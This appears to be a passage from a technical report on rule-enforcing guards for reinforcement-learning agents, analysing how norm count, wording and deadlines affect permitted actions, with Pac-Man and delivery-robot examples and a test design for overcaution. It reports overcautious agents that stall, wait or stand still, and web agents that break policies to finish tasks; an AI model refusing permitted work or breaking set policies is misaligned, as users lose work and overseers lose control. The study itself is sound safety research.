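The last column accounts for the others, because the policy can choose only among actions that tie for the fewest violations, and ties become rare as the number of norms grows. With 30 norms, the guard leaves a single action in about two-thirds of states, so the Q-values have no effect there. The guard allows the action with the highest Q-value with probability 0.90 for one norm, 0.42 for ten and 0.29 for thirty. Choosing one of the five actions at random would select it with probability 0.20.

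Adding norms also makes the guard use its fallback for deadlocks more often. The expected number of actions that break no norm is 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls from 4.5 with one norm to 1.7 with 10 and 0.2 with 30. With 30 norms of this kind, the guard uses the fallback for most decisions, even if the designer thinks of it as an emergency procedure.

Blocking actions is correct when they would also have led to more violations later, so a small permitted set is not in itself a loss. But whenever the guard blocks an action because it violates one more norm now, it can block a good path, as it did with the delivery robot at the fork. Adding norms creates this risk in more states.

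### How drafting changes the count

A difference of one violation can decide which action the guard allows, so wording that changes a count by one can decide it too. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the delivery robot, too late for it to brake. It can drive on and hit the pedestrian, or swerve onto a lawn. Driving on breaks one norm, "do not collide with people". The count for swerving depends on the wording of the norms about the lawn.

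| Norms about the lawn | V(s, swerve) | V(s, drive on) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the grass" | 1 | 1 | both |
| "Do not flatten grass" and "Do not leave tracks in grass" | 2 | 1 | drive on |
| "Keep off the grass", "Keep out of private gardens" and "Stay on paved surfaces" | 3 | 1 | drive on |
| "Keep to paved public ways" | 1 | 1 | both |

Swerving is the same act in every row. In the second row, the designer split one norm into two, which doubled its weight. In the third, three overlapping norms each count the act once. In both cases, a few trivial violations outweigh a grave one, so the guard forces the robot to hit the pedestrian. The other two rows are also worrying, because a tie leaves the decision to Q-values that may reflect only delivery times.

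Designers can easily create this kind of overlap by accident. Someone who combines a traffic code, a company's safety manual and a customer's house rules may import the same prohibition three times in different words. Even a small norm base can contain overlap. Neufeld derived a second prohibition, on entering dangerous areas, to keep the merchant out of them. Walking through one dangerous cell therefore adds one violation on the way in and another inside. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether the agent walked through one dangerous cell or broke two unrelated norms.

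Neufeld also duplicates norms on purpose, to make one outrank another. Suppose one norm requires action a, a less important one requires action b, and the agent cannot do both. The original supervisor counts rules, so the designer can enter the first norm twice. Choosing b then breaks two rules and choosing a breaks one. In the revised supervisor, an exact copy has no effect, so the designer has to invent a new term, declare that a counts as fulfilling it, and make the new term obligatory too.

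Duplicating a norm to give it more weight works for a pair of norms but scales badly. A norm with one added copy counts as two violations, so the guard will still break it to avoid three trivial breaches. To outweigh any combination of ten minor norms, it has to appear eleven times, and the designer has to revise that number whenever the list of minor norms grows. Explicit weights would be more direct, and Neufeld names weighted violations as a possible extension of the method.

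### When no action is best for every norm

Copying a norm doesn't change which actions the guard permits in a state where some action is at least as good as any other on each norm taken separately. The actions with the fewest violations are then exactly those that are best for every norm, however many copies the designer adds. For the merchant under attack, ten copies of either norm would still leave unloading as the only permitted action, even though the state is a deadlock.

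Where no such action exists, the weights determine which action the guard permits. This happens in about 81% of states in the toy model with 30 norms, where a deadlock almost never involves a norm that all five actions break. Any action the guard permits in these states breaks some norm that another action obeys, so adding enough copies of that norm would make the guard block the permitted action.

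Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), give a version of this requirement that covers the whole run. They train an agent with each norm as a separate objective, alongside the task. For norm i, let Qᵢ(s,a) be minus the expected discounted number of times that the agent will break this norm if it takes action a now and afterwards does whatever is best for norm i alone. The highest possible value is 0, for an agent that never breaks the norm again. Let Bᵢ(s) be the set of actions with the highest Qᵢ in state s. Their Condition 1 is

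B₁(s) ∩ B₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Bₙ(s) ≠ ∅ in every state s

In words, every state must offer at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once.

They prove that if the condition holds, a maximally compliant policy exists, one that is optimal for every norm from every state. In each state, this policy takes an action from the intersection. Every action it takes is optimal for norm 1, so the policy is optimal for norm 1, and the same argument applies to each of the other norms. By a companion theorem, this policy has the lowest discounted violation count that any policy can achieve, for each norm separately. Conversely, if a policy is optimal for every norm from every state, the action it takes in a state s must belong to all the sets Bᵢ(s).

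Two norms are enough to break the condition. Neufeld and colleagues require the merchant to reach the market before sunset and forbid it to enter dangerous areas, on a map where every route to the market crosses one. Put the merchant at the edge of that area with just enough time left:

| Action | Violations of "reach the market by sunset" | Violations of "stay out of danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 1 |
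| Wait | 1 | 0 |

The best action for the first norm is to cross and the best for the second is to wait, so no action is best for both. The norms conflict only because of the map, and a designer won't find the problem by reading the norm base. The same kind of conflict arises at the delivery robot's fork when the road has narrow stretches, because the road is best for the norm about grass and the lawn is best for the norm about parked cars.

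Adding a norm cannot repair such a state. It can only remove actions from the intersection, namely those that are not optimal under that norm, so the intersection shrinks or stays the same, and an empty intersection stays empty. To get actions back into the intersection, the designer has to remove a norm, narrow one or add an exception to one.

Adding a norm can also enlarge the guard's permitted set. If action A breaks no norms and action B breaks one, the guard permits only A. If a new norm then forbids A, each action breaks one norm and the guard permits both. The guard therefore does not show that the norms no longer share a best action. It also reports no deadlock for the merchant at the edge of the danger, because waiting does not yet break any norm.

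A fewest-violation guard can be unsafe even when Condition 1 holds. The condition always holds with a single norm, yet vegan Pac-Man can still get trapped between scared ghosts, because the guard, unlike the values Qᵢ, does not account for the future.

### Norms with deadlines

The sunset norm causes a further difficulty because no action breaks it before sunset, even if the merchant can no longer reach the market in time. Neufeld and colleagues define each norm by the pattern of events that breaks it. Here, the merchant is at home and then stays away from the market until sunset. In temporal logic this is ♢(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)), where ♢ means "at some point" and U means "until". The pattern is complete only when the sun goes down.

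The guard's current logic leaves out norms of this kind, but suppose a designer extended it to record the violation when it occurs. If the market is six steps away, the dangerous area is at the start of the road, and sunset is at step 10, the merchant has to leave by step 4. At that step, setting off violates one norm because of the danger and waiting violates none, so the guard makes the merchant wait, as it did at steps 1 to 3. At sunset, no action can get the merchant to the market in time, so the missed deadline adds one violation to every action's count and doesn't change which actions the guard permits.

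The deadline would affect the guard's choice only if the merchant happened to be one step from the market just before sunset. The guard counts violations of norms about the present moment in full at every step, so the more of these norms there are, the more often one will stop the agent from moving ahead. The deadline otherwise does nothing to offset them. When Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant with only the prohibition on danger, it circled near its home until the episode ended. A guard that enforced both the prohibition and the deadline would keep it there too.

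Some norms with a time limit avoid this problem. An obligation to maintain something until a deadline, such as leaving the lights on until sunrise, is violated at the step where the agent stops complying. The guard can detect this if the state records that the obligation is still in force. For obligations to achieve something by a deadline, the designer can work out the latest safe departure and add a norm to leave by step 4. Waiting at step 4 would then also violate one norm, and the Q-values would break the tie. The designer needs reliable knowledge of travel times and must add one norm for each starting point.

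Tracking the time limits also increases the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues add a small memory to the agent's state for each norm. If each memory records only whether a time limit is running, ten such norms can multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although the agent may never reach many of those states.

### Norms learned from demonstrations

Some norm bases are strict because the agent infers its norms by watching others who already follow them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a deliberately conservative rule for doing this. If the agent has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats all of them as permitted. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

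They tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to walk to the shopping baskets. The floor is a grid of 437 squares, or 349 without the goal and the squares the agent cannot enter. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent derived a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349, or 80%. This restricts the agent more than 30 random norms do in the toy model.

Most of these obligations are probably not norms in the ordinary sense. The demonstrations came from one trained agent that lost a point for every step and 50 for each violation, so it had learned to take short routes as well as avoid violations. A shopper who goes round the other side of a shelf breaks no supermarket rule, but the learner would classify the detour as forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, and a "forbidden" one may just be suboptimal.

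The strictness helped in their experiment. The constrained agent completed the task almost every time from the start of training and committed no violations while learning. An ordinary Q-learning agent needed around 1,500 episodes to become good at the task. The constrained agent lost little by copying the demonstrated routes because they were good, the environment was deterministic, and the task stayed the same.

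A fewest-violation guard that used these norms elsewhere would be harder to justify, because it counts breaking a habit the same as breaking a rule. Suppose the learned action in some square is "north" and another shopper is now standing there. Going north breaks the norm against collisions. Going east breaks the learned obligation to go north and, if the designer has also entered the prohibitions on unobserved actions, a second norm. In that case the guard picks north, which breaks fewer norms, and sends the agent into the other shopper.

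In a square that no demonstrator visited, however, the learned norms exclude nothing. Every action there is unobserved and therefore forbidden, so all the violation counts tie. Scheutz and Little name unfamiliar states as the main limitation of their method in environments where actions can have unexpected results.

More demonstrations loosen the norms only if they show different actions in the same state, since a second observed action turns an obligation into a choice. If norm-abiding shoppers take some harmless action on 5% of their visits to a square, the chance of missing it in 60 independent visits is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the demonstrator never takes it, no number of demonstrations will show that it is allowed. Designers who want to learn norms this way should therefore collect demonstrations from people with different habits and destinations, and have someone review the obligations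 that rest on a single demonstrator.

### When many norms do little harm

The toy model assumes that all the norms apply at once and that each forbids its own random selection of actions. Real norm bases can be much less restrictive. A traffic code has hundreds of rules, but few of them concern a car waiting at a particular junction. If a norm base has 30 norms and only 3 apply in any one state, the toy formula gives an expected 3.7 permitted actions out of 5 and a deadlock probability of about 0.0015. The risk of deadlock depends on how many norms apply at once, which is hard to infer from the total number of norms.

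Norms that forbid exactly the same actions also do little harm by themselves. Thirty of them leave the same set of permitted actions as one would, with an expected size of 4.5. The overlap becomes dangerous only when these norms conflict with a different one, as they did for the pedestrian, because the guard then counts breaking them as thirty violations.

Priorities help when two norms directly contradict each other, because the guard stops counting the lower-priority one. They cannot settle the merchant's dilemma, because "reach the market" and "stay out of danger" do not contradict each other in the guard's logic. A ranking can work if it governs what the agent learns. Neufeld and colleagues prove that once the designer has put the norms in a strict order, there is always a policy that is best for the first norm, then best for the second among the policies that remain, and so on, even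 where Condition 1 fails.

Permissions can undo some of the tightening by creating exceptions. In one of Neufeld's tests, the merchant had to be environmentally friendly, which ruled out taking wood, but it was allowed to take some if it was carrying none. The guarded merchant collected one piece, left the other trees alone and gathered ore as usual. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni instead write the exception into the norm, by replacing a general obligation and its exception with a single obligation that applies only when the exception does not. They call this tedious but possible.

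A permission can fail to create an exception to a norm. Suppose a norm forbids proceeding at a red light and a permission allows turning right when it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, so under the revised definition of a violation, the turn still breaks the norm, and the permission does not change the number of violations. Neufeld had to adjust the algorithm so that the permission could cancel the violation.

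Permissions can also change what the agent learns. In one version of vegan Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost after it first broke the norm against eating them. Over 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain prohibition. They suggest that the extra points from permitted ghosts led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating one.

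Finally, an extra norm does little harm if it forbids only what the policy doesn't need. The norm that steered vegetarian Pac-Man away from risky spots left its win rate about the same, at 90.1% compared with 89.3%. One such spot was in a part of the maze with no food pellets, so Pac-Man did not need to go there to win. Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm of the same form to the vegan game, but this one marked the cells with power pellets as dangerous, so that the ghosts would never become edible. The win rate fell from 90.7% to 13.9%. Pac-Man could still have won without power pellets, but the norm created four new places where ghosts could corner it. Its Q-values had not changed and still favored moves that the guard blocked, so it sometimes stood still until a ghost ate it. In a third version, the norm covered whole regions around the power pellets, including food that Pac-Man needed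 to win, and Pac-Man lost every game.

In both of the stricter versions, Pac-Man ate no ghosts. With the ban on power pellets, he ate about 43 fewer ghosts per 1,000 games than under the plain vegan norm, but won about 770 fewer games.

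## Testing a guard for overcaution

A fall in wins this steep does not by itself prove that a guard is overcautious, because part of the fall may be unavoidable when the agent obeys a norm that conflicts with the task. A test has to separate that part from the avoidable part. It should also show whether the avoidable part comes from the permitted sets or from Q-values that the agent learned without the guard, since retraining fixes only the Q-values.

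### Four agents on one task

Fix the task, the maps, the norm base and the random seeds, then run four agents:

1. The unguarded agent, trained on the task reward alone.
2. The guarded agent, with the same Q-values and the guard switched on.
3. The retrained agent, which learned the task reward under the guard and keeps the guard on during the test.
4. The norm-trained agent, which learned to avoid violations as well as to earn reward. Run it once with the guard off and once with it on.

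For each agent, record the average reward J and the average number of violations over the whole run. The same code should count violations for all four, so for the unguarded runs the guard counts without blocking anything. The yardstick is the agent with the highest reward among those that break no more norms than the guarded agent. Then

price of the norms = J(unguarded) − J(yardstick)

avoidable loss = J(yardstick) − J(guarded)

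cured by retraining = J(retrained) − J(guarded)

The avoidable loss is measured against the best agent trained so far, so the result is a lower limit. The third figure is evidence of a fix only if the retrained agent breaks no more norms than the guarded one.

The delivery robot and the car make useful calibration cases, because a tester can check the results by hand. Violations are in brackets.

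| Case | Unguarded | Guarded | Retrained | Norm-trained, guard off | Price of the norms | Avoidable loss | Cured by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, k = 2 | 8 (1) | 5 (2) | 5 (2) | 8 (1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fork, k = 0 | 8 (1) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Private road, two-way | 7 (1) | 3 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row shows why the norm-trained agent needs a run with the guard off. With the guard on, it could not take the lawn and would earn only 5. The loss of 3 would still show up in this case, because the unguarded agent also breaks few enough norms to be used for comparison. But when the unguarded agent breaks more norms than the guarded one, only a norm-trained agent with the guard off can reveal a good path that the guard blocks.

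The retrained agent, by contrast, still needs its guard to avoid violations. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that control agents trained with a safety filter earned up to 7.3% more reward than agents trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations. When the experimenters removed the filter for evaluation, all the agents violated the constraints.

The number of test games also affects how precise a win rate is. For a win rate p over n games, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which at 90% is 3 percentage points for 100 games and about 1 for 1,000. In their 2021 tests, Neufeld and colleagues saw vegetarian Pac-Man's win rate drop from 94% to 87% when they added the norm against risky spots. Each figure came from 100 games, so the drop was less than two standard errors of the difference. It did not reappear in the batches of 1,000 games, which used a better-trained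 agent.

### What to log

Total reward shows that something went wrong but not where. At every step, the test should therefore also log:

- the share of available actions that the guard permits, leaving out states with only one available action;
- whether the guard overrides the policy, meaning that the action with the highest Q-value is outside G(s);
- whether the state is a normative deadlock.

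The guard never receives the Q-values, so the logging code has to sit on the policy's side. There it can also record how much each override costs:

gap = (highest Q-value of any available action) − (Q-value of the action taken)

If the Q-values are exact and the discount factor is 1, the gaps over a run add up, on average, to how much less reward the agent earns with the guard than without it. The Q-value of the action taken equals its reward plus the highest Q-value in the next state. In the sum, that highest Q-value cancels with the same value in the next step's gap, leaving the highest Q-value at the start minus the reward earned.

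On the two-way private road, driving on from the entrance is worth 8 to the unguarded car and turning back is worth −1 + 7 = 6, a gap of 2. Back at the junction, the private road is still worth 7 and the detour 5, so taking the detour adds another gap of 2. The total of 4 is the difference between the unguarded return of 7 and the guarded return of 3. Learned Q-values are approximate, but the designer can still add up the gaps for each state to decide where to look first. A large gap doesn't prove overcaution, because it includes the return the car must give up to follow the norms.

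Violation counts should also be checked for exceptions to norms that the agent itself brought about, because an agent that lowers its count this way is not a fair basis for comparison. Alcaraz records violations and defeated norms separately, and marks the defeats the agent is responsible for. In one of the 2022 Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues, eating a ghost gave Pac-Man permission to eat another of the same color. Over 1,000 games, it committed 57 violations but ate 68 ghosts.

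### Adding and duplicating norms

The next step is to start with an empty norm base and add the norms one at a time, rerunning the guarded agent with unchanged Q-values after each addition. The run with no norms is a control and must reproduce the unguarded results exactly. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* includes a similar check for its norm-trained agents. Once a permission to eat the ghost overrode the prohibition, these agents had the same win rate, score and number of ghosts eaten as the ordinary Q-learning agent.

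The effect of a norm depends on which others are in force, so the tester should repeat the series in several different orders. With ten norms, each order takes 11 runs. The reward an agent must give up to follow the norms also changes as the set of norms changes. If the guarded agent's reward drops sharply, the tester should therefore train a new comparison agent on the norms in force at that point.

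Duplicating norms takes less work, because it needs no new games. The tester adds a reworded copy of one norm, which the guard counts separately, and recomputes the permitted set for every state in the log. If the set changes in any state, the guard's decision there depends on how many times the designer wrote the norm down. One copy may not be enough to reveal this, so a stricter version adds as many copies as there are norms in the base, which makes the copied norm outweigh all the others combined. The tester repeats this for each norm.

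| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The guarded agent and the yardstick lose the same amount of reward | The norms are costly, but the test has found no avoidable loss |
| Retraining closes the gap to the yardstick without extra violations | The Q-values ranked the permitted actions badly |
| A norm-trained agent with the guard off beats the retrained agent and breaks no more norms | The guard probably blocks good paths, unless the retrained agent needed more training |
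| A norm-trained agent breaks fewer norms than the guarded agent | The guarded agent commits violations it could have avoided |
| Small permitted sets but few overrides | The policy already prefers what the guard permits, though a new policy may not |
| Many overrides, followed by waiting or turning back | The agent keeps heading for actions that the guard blocks |
| Frequent deadlocks | The norms conflict, or the agent walks into traps |
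| A duplicated norm changes permitted sets | The wording of the norm base is setting priorities by accident |

### A large loss from a small norm base

The miniature Pac-Man experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* resembles this design. The five-by-three grid contains 11 food pellets, and a ghost and a power pellet start in opposite corners. The ghost moves at random. The agent gains 500 points for winning and loses 500 for being eaten. The highest possible score without eating the ghost is 599. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

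The norm base has one obligation, to be benevolent. Under its counts-as norms, eating a person is not benevolent, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating that ghost. Of the two norm-trained agents, one subtracted a weighted penalty for violations from its reward, and the other gave the norm strict priority over reward. They learned the same policy, so their results are identical.

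| Agent | Guard | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Norm-trained, weighted penalty | off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Norm-trained, norm first | off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Q-learning | on | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Norm-trained, weighted penalty | on | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Norm-trained, norm first | on | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

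With the guard off, the norm-trained agents ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, so they can't serve as the yardstick for a guarded agent that ate none. With the guard on, they ate one. Pac-Man ran into that ghost just as it ate the power pellet, which the guard does not count as a violation. The best compliant score is therefore 448.23, and the results are

price of the norm = 441.71 − 448.23 = −6.52

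avoidable loss = 448.23 − 25.22 = 423.01

A norm cannot raise the best achievable score, because the unguarded agent was free to play as the yardstick did. The yardstick's higher score means either that the unguarded agent had not found the best policy or that chance slightly favored the yardstick. Either way, the norm explains none of the measured drop from 441.71 to 25.22.

Leaving the ghost alone lowers a good player's score by much less than the 0.851 × 200 = 170 points per game that the unguarded agent earned from ghosts. The yardstick agent gave up the same ghost points but won 17.8 percentage points more games than the unguarded agent, which was worth 178 points. Treating the lost ghost points as the norm's effect would therefore overstate the norm's share of the guarded agent's loss. It would attribute 170 points to the norm and 246 to the guard. Of those 246 points, 219 would come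 from the fall of 21.9 percentage points in the win rate, if every game that Pac-Man did not win ended in its death, and the remaining 27 from uneaten pellets and wasted time.

Because the yardstick agent played under the same guard, all of the measured loss comes from the Q-values. The experiment didn't include a retrained agent, so it can't show how much of the loss retraining would recover. The results also can't show whether the guard blocked even better paths, because every agent that complied well enough had the guard on. Any further loss is at most 599 − 448 = 151 points.

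This large loss occurred with effectively one prohibition, so designers need to test the guard even when the norm base is short.

### Why the guard cost less in a larger maze

The other Pac-Man tests used a 20-by-11 maze with 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The highest possible score is about 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues used a "hungry" policy, which learned to hunt scared ghosts, and a "safe" policy, which could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones during training and so learned to avoid them all.

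| Policy and norms | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: safe, no guard | 100 | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| 2021: safe, vegan | 100 | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| 2021: hungry, no guard | 100 | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| 2021: hungry, vegan | 100 | 92% | 1,212 | 0 / 0 |
| 2021: hungry, vegetarian | 100 | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| 2021: hungry, vegetarian, risky spots off limits | 100 | 87% | 1,336 | 0 / 0.88 |
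| 2022: safe, no guard | 1,000 | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.060 |
| 2022: safe, vegan | 1,000 | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| 2022: hungry, no guard | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| 2022: hungry, vegan | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| 2022: hungry, vegetarian | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
| 2022: hungry, vegetarian, risky spots off limits | 1,000 | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 / 0.81 |
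| 2022: hungry, vegan, power pellets off limits | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| 2022: hungry, vegan, power-pellet regions off limits | 1,000 | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

Under the plain vegan norm, the hungry agent's score fell by about 300 points in 2021 and 400 in 2022, but it won as often as before. Most of the drop came from points it no longer earned by eating ghosts. The safe agent's score did not fall, because its Q-values did not favor chasing ghosts.

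*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* also tested a norm-trained agent in this maze, which supplies a yardstick for the same prohibition.

| Agent | Guard | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 1,669 |
| Q-learning | on | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 43 |
| Norm-trained | off | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 34 |
| Norm-trained | on | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 21 |

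The baseline here is the norm-trained agent with the guard off, because it ate fewer ghosts and scored more than the guarded Q-learning agent. The norm accounts for a loss of 1,545.91 − 1,228.40 = 317.51 points, and the avoidable loss is 1,228.40 − 1,216.41 = 11.99 points. Chance differences in the number of wins alone give the avoidable loss a standard error of about 12 points, so it may well be zero.

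Two differences between the games probably explain why the loss was so much smaller in the larger maze. First, a scared ghost and the cells next to it can take up 5 of the 15 cells in the small grid, but only about 5% of the larger maze, where Pac-Man can usually collect food somewhere else. Second, the agents learned differently. In the small game, the agent stored a separate Q-value for every action in every state. If it ate the ghost promptly during training, it had little experience of states where a scared ghost stays uneaten, and the guard keeps it in those states. In the larger maze, the agents estimated Q-values from general features such as distances, so what they learned in one state carried over to others. Logs of the overrides in both games would help to test these explanations.

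Once power pellets were off limits, the same guard sharply lowered scores in this maze, to an average of 28. The best game scored 1,340, close to the maximum of 1,370, so the guard left a nearly perfect route open when the ghosts moved favorably. Neufeld and colleagues did not train an agent on this norm base, so we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable.

Comparing a guarded agent with a poor baseline can also hide a loss in score. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* reports another test, in which Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The guarded Q-learning agent scored 1,351 and ate no orange ghosts. A norm-trained agent scored only 1,226 because its features did not distinguish the two colors, so it avoided both ghosts. Against this baseline, the guard does not appear to lower the score. With a separate feature for each color, the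 norm-trained agent scored 1,424, 73 points more than the guarded agent. But it ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, so it is not a suitable baseline either. An agent trained to put the norm strictly first was even less useful because it never left its starting position in the larger maze.

### Where violations remained

In the 2022 vegan tests, nearly all the violations the guard reported happened when Pac-Man had a scared ghost on either side. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two situations can force a violation of the vegan norm: two ghosts in a corridor or at a corner, or one ghost at the mouth of a dead end. Pac-Man can always stop, and two ghosts can block at most two directions, so Pac-Man always has a lawful move in a cell with three or more exits. The dead-end situation occurred only once in 2,000 games.

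Such a deadlock may have resulted from an earlier, permitted move into the corridor. The norm-trained agent's results suggest that this happened often. Under the same guard, it ate 21 ghosts per 1,000 games while the Q-learning agent ate 43, so about half of the Q-learning agent's violations were avoidable. In the small maze, the guard lowered the score by hundreds of points but allowed no violations. It barely lowered the reward in the larger maze, but it allowed violations there that the norm-trained agent avoided.

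### Experiments that add norms

No published experiment varies the number of norms given to a fewest-violation guard while holding the task fixed. The Pac-Man tests come closest, but they change both the number of norms and what the norms forbid. Forbidding risky spots did little harm, while forbidding power pellets did a lot, so in these few cases the content of a norm seems to matter more than the number of norms.

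Some experiments vary the number of constraints without such a guard. *System III* (2023) trains simulated robots on a fixed goal task with different numbers of safety constraints, and finds that higher reward tends to go with lower constraint satisfaction. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares tasks with two and three types of constraint. It notes that a speed limit is probably redundant when collisions and leaving the track are already limited, because speeding can lead to both. Both papers build the constraints into training, so their agents have no permitted sets to measure.

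*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, groups 375 tasks by the number of policies in force. Agents completed a roughly constant share of tasks across the groups, but the share they completed without breaking a policy fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with more than five. Some of this fall is expected because each added policy is another one the agent can break. An agent that obeys each policy 90% of the time, independently, would fully obey a set of six policies only 53% of the time. The tasks also differ between groups, which could explain part of the fall. The agents kept completing tasks while breaking more policies, so they were not overcautious.

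### What NormGym can show

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar community's norm while pursuing its own task. The agent enters a grid world, such as a café, as a newcomer with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, for example that everyone must leave by the left door. The agent is not told the norm, but it sees a public sanction whenever anyone breaks it. After 200 steps of interaction, it uses what it has learned in new episodes of up to 100 steps.

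The benchmark reports task success, which gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals, and joint success, which requires both goals and no violations. Overcaution would appear as unfinished tasks without violations. The two scores don't count those episodes separately, but they do set an upper limit on their number. In a familiar layout, Claude Opus 5 had 95.7% task success and 55.3% joint success. It left at most 8.6% of episodes unfinished, which would be the figure if it reached one goal in each of them. At least four-fifths of its joint success failures were therefore finished tasks that involved a violation, the opposite of overcaution. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its task success was 99.7% and its joint success 90.7%, so being told the norm did not make it give up on tasks.

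Their ordinary reinforcement learning agents look much more cautious. One reached 100% task success when trained without penalties. With penalties of 20 points for a violation and 5 for a collision, its task success fell to 10.7%, while joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. It waited on about 55% of steps and did nothing but wait in 19.3% of episodes. Because both penalties changed together, the violation penalty may not explain all of the drop. An extra reward for moving towards the goal raised task success to 39.0% but joint success only to 8.7%, so the agent had mostly not learned to finish lawfully.

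NormGym can therefore reveal overcaution, but its published results don't cover guards, and each episode has only one norm. It has the parts needed for a guard test. One reference planner ignores the norm, finishes every task and breaks the norm in every episode. Another takes the norm into account and finishes every task without violations, so it can serve as the baseline. A tester could give a fewest-violation guard the true norm and place it in front of the first planner. The shortest route breaks the norm in every test episode, so the guard would have to intervene each time. Under the left-door norm, for example, the guard would stop a planner heading for the bottom door only when it reached that door, like the car at the private road. Combining several compatible norms in the same episodes would then provide the missing experiment on the number of norms.

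## Looking further ahead while the agent runs

When tests show that a guard blocks good paths, the designer can make the guard count violations over more steps without changing the trained policy. The number of steps counted is the lookahead horizon, h, which is 1 for the fewest-violation guard.

### What a longer horizon changes

Let Wₕ(s) be the fewest expected violations over the next h steps from state s, with W₀(s) = 0. A guard with horizon h permits the actions that minimize

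Cₕ(s,a) = V(s,a) + E[Wₕ₋₁(s′)]

and Wₕ(s) is that minimum. At the fork where the delivery robot chooses between the lawn and a road with two narrow stretches (k = 2), the counts are:

| Horizon | Lawn | Road | Permitted | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | road | road |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | road | road |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | both | lawn |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | lawn | lawn |

At horizon 3 the violation counts tie, so the robot takes the lawn, which has the higher Q-value. With one narrow stretch, the counts tie at every horizon of 3 or more, and the robot recovers the 3 points it lost. If the road is clean, the robot takes it at every horizon.

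A horizon of 2 is enough to block the approach to the one-way private road, because the forced violation comes at the second step. On the two-way road, lookahead changes nothing, and the car still needs retraining to avoid its wasted trip.

A longer horizon can also make a choice worse if it is still too short. Suppose the lawn is closed and the robot must choose between a road with one violation at step 3 and an alley with violations at steps 4 and 5. At horizon 1 the counts tie, and the robot correctly takes the road because it earns more. At horizon 3 the guard counts one violation on the road and none in the alley, so the robot takes the alley and commits two. The guard does not rule out the alley until the horizon reaches 5. A designer who tests one longer horizon and finds no improvement should try others.

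The guard's violation reports help the designer choose a horizon. For each deadlock in the log, the designer can trace the run back to the last state where another action would have avoided it. The horizon has to be long enough to cover the steps from that state to the deadlock, as well as any violations that follow on the alternative route.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. With b actions in every state, there are bʰ action sequences of length h, so an agent with four moves has 256 sequences at horizon 4 and 4,096 at horizon 6. If another creature also moves in one of four directions at each step, it has 4,096 possible paths for each of the agent's six-step plans, which makes almost 17 million combinations. The recursion for Wₕ avoids listing sequences because it works backwards and stores one number per state. On a grid with 7,500 open cells, four moves and a horizon of 6,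 that takes 180,000 evaluations if only the agent's position matters. But one moving creature raises the number of states to 7,500², or about 56 million.

### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter use a logic solver to search for plans and call the result a policy fix. They designed it for norms that appear after training, when retraining would take too long. One of their examples is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic code but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed.

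The search uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes rules that describe a valid solution and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. Some rules are weak constraints, which a solution may break at a stated cost. The method works as follows:

1. When the agent breaks a norm, the planner takes over the choice of actions. In the experiments it does so from the first step.
2. The planner receives the current state and the policy's ranking of the actions.
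3. One part of the program generates sequences of up to h actions and works out where each would lead.
4. A second part tests each sequence against everything the environment might do. It asks whether any behavior of the environment could lead to a violation, which is stricter than asking whether the agent might get through without one.
5. The solver picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty in the worst case. Among equals, it picks the one closest to the policy's preferences.
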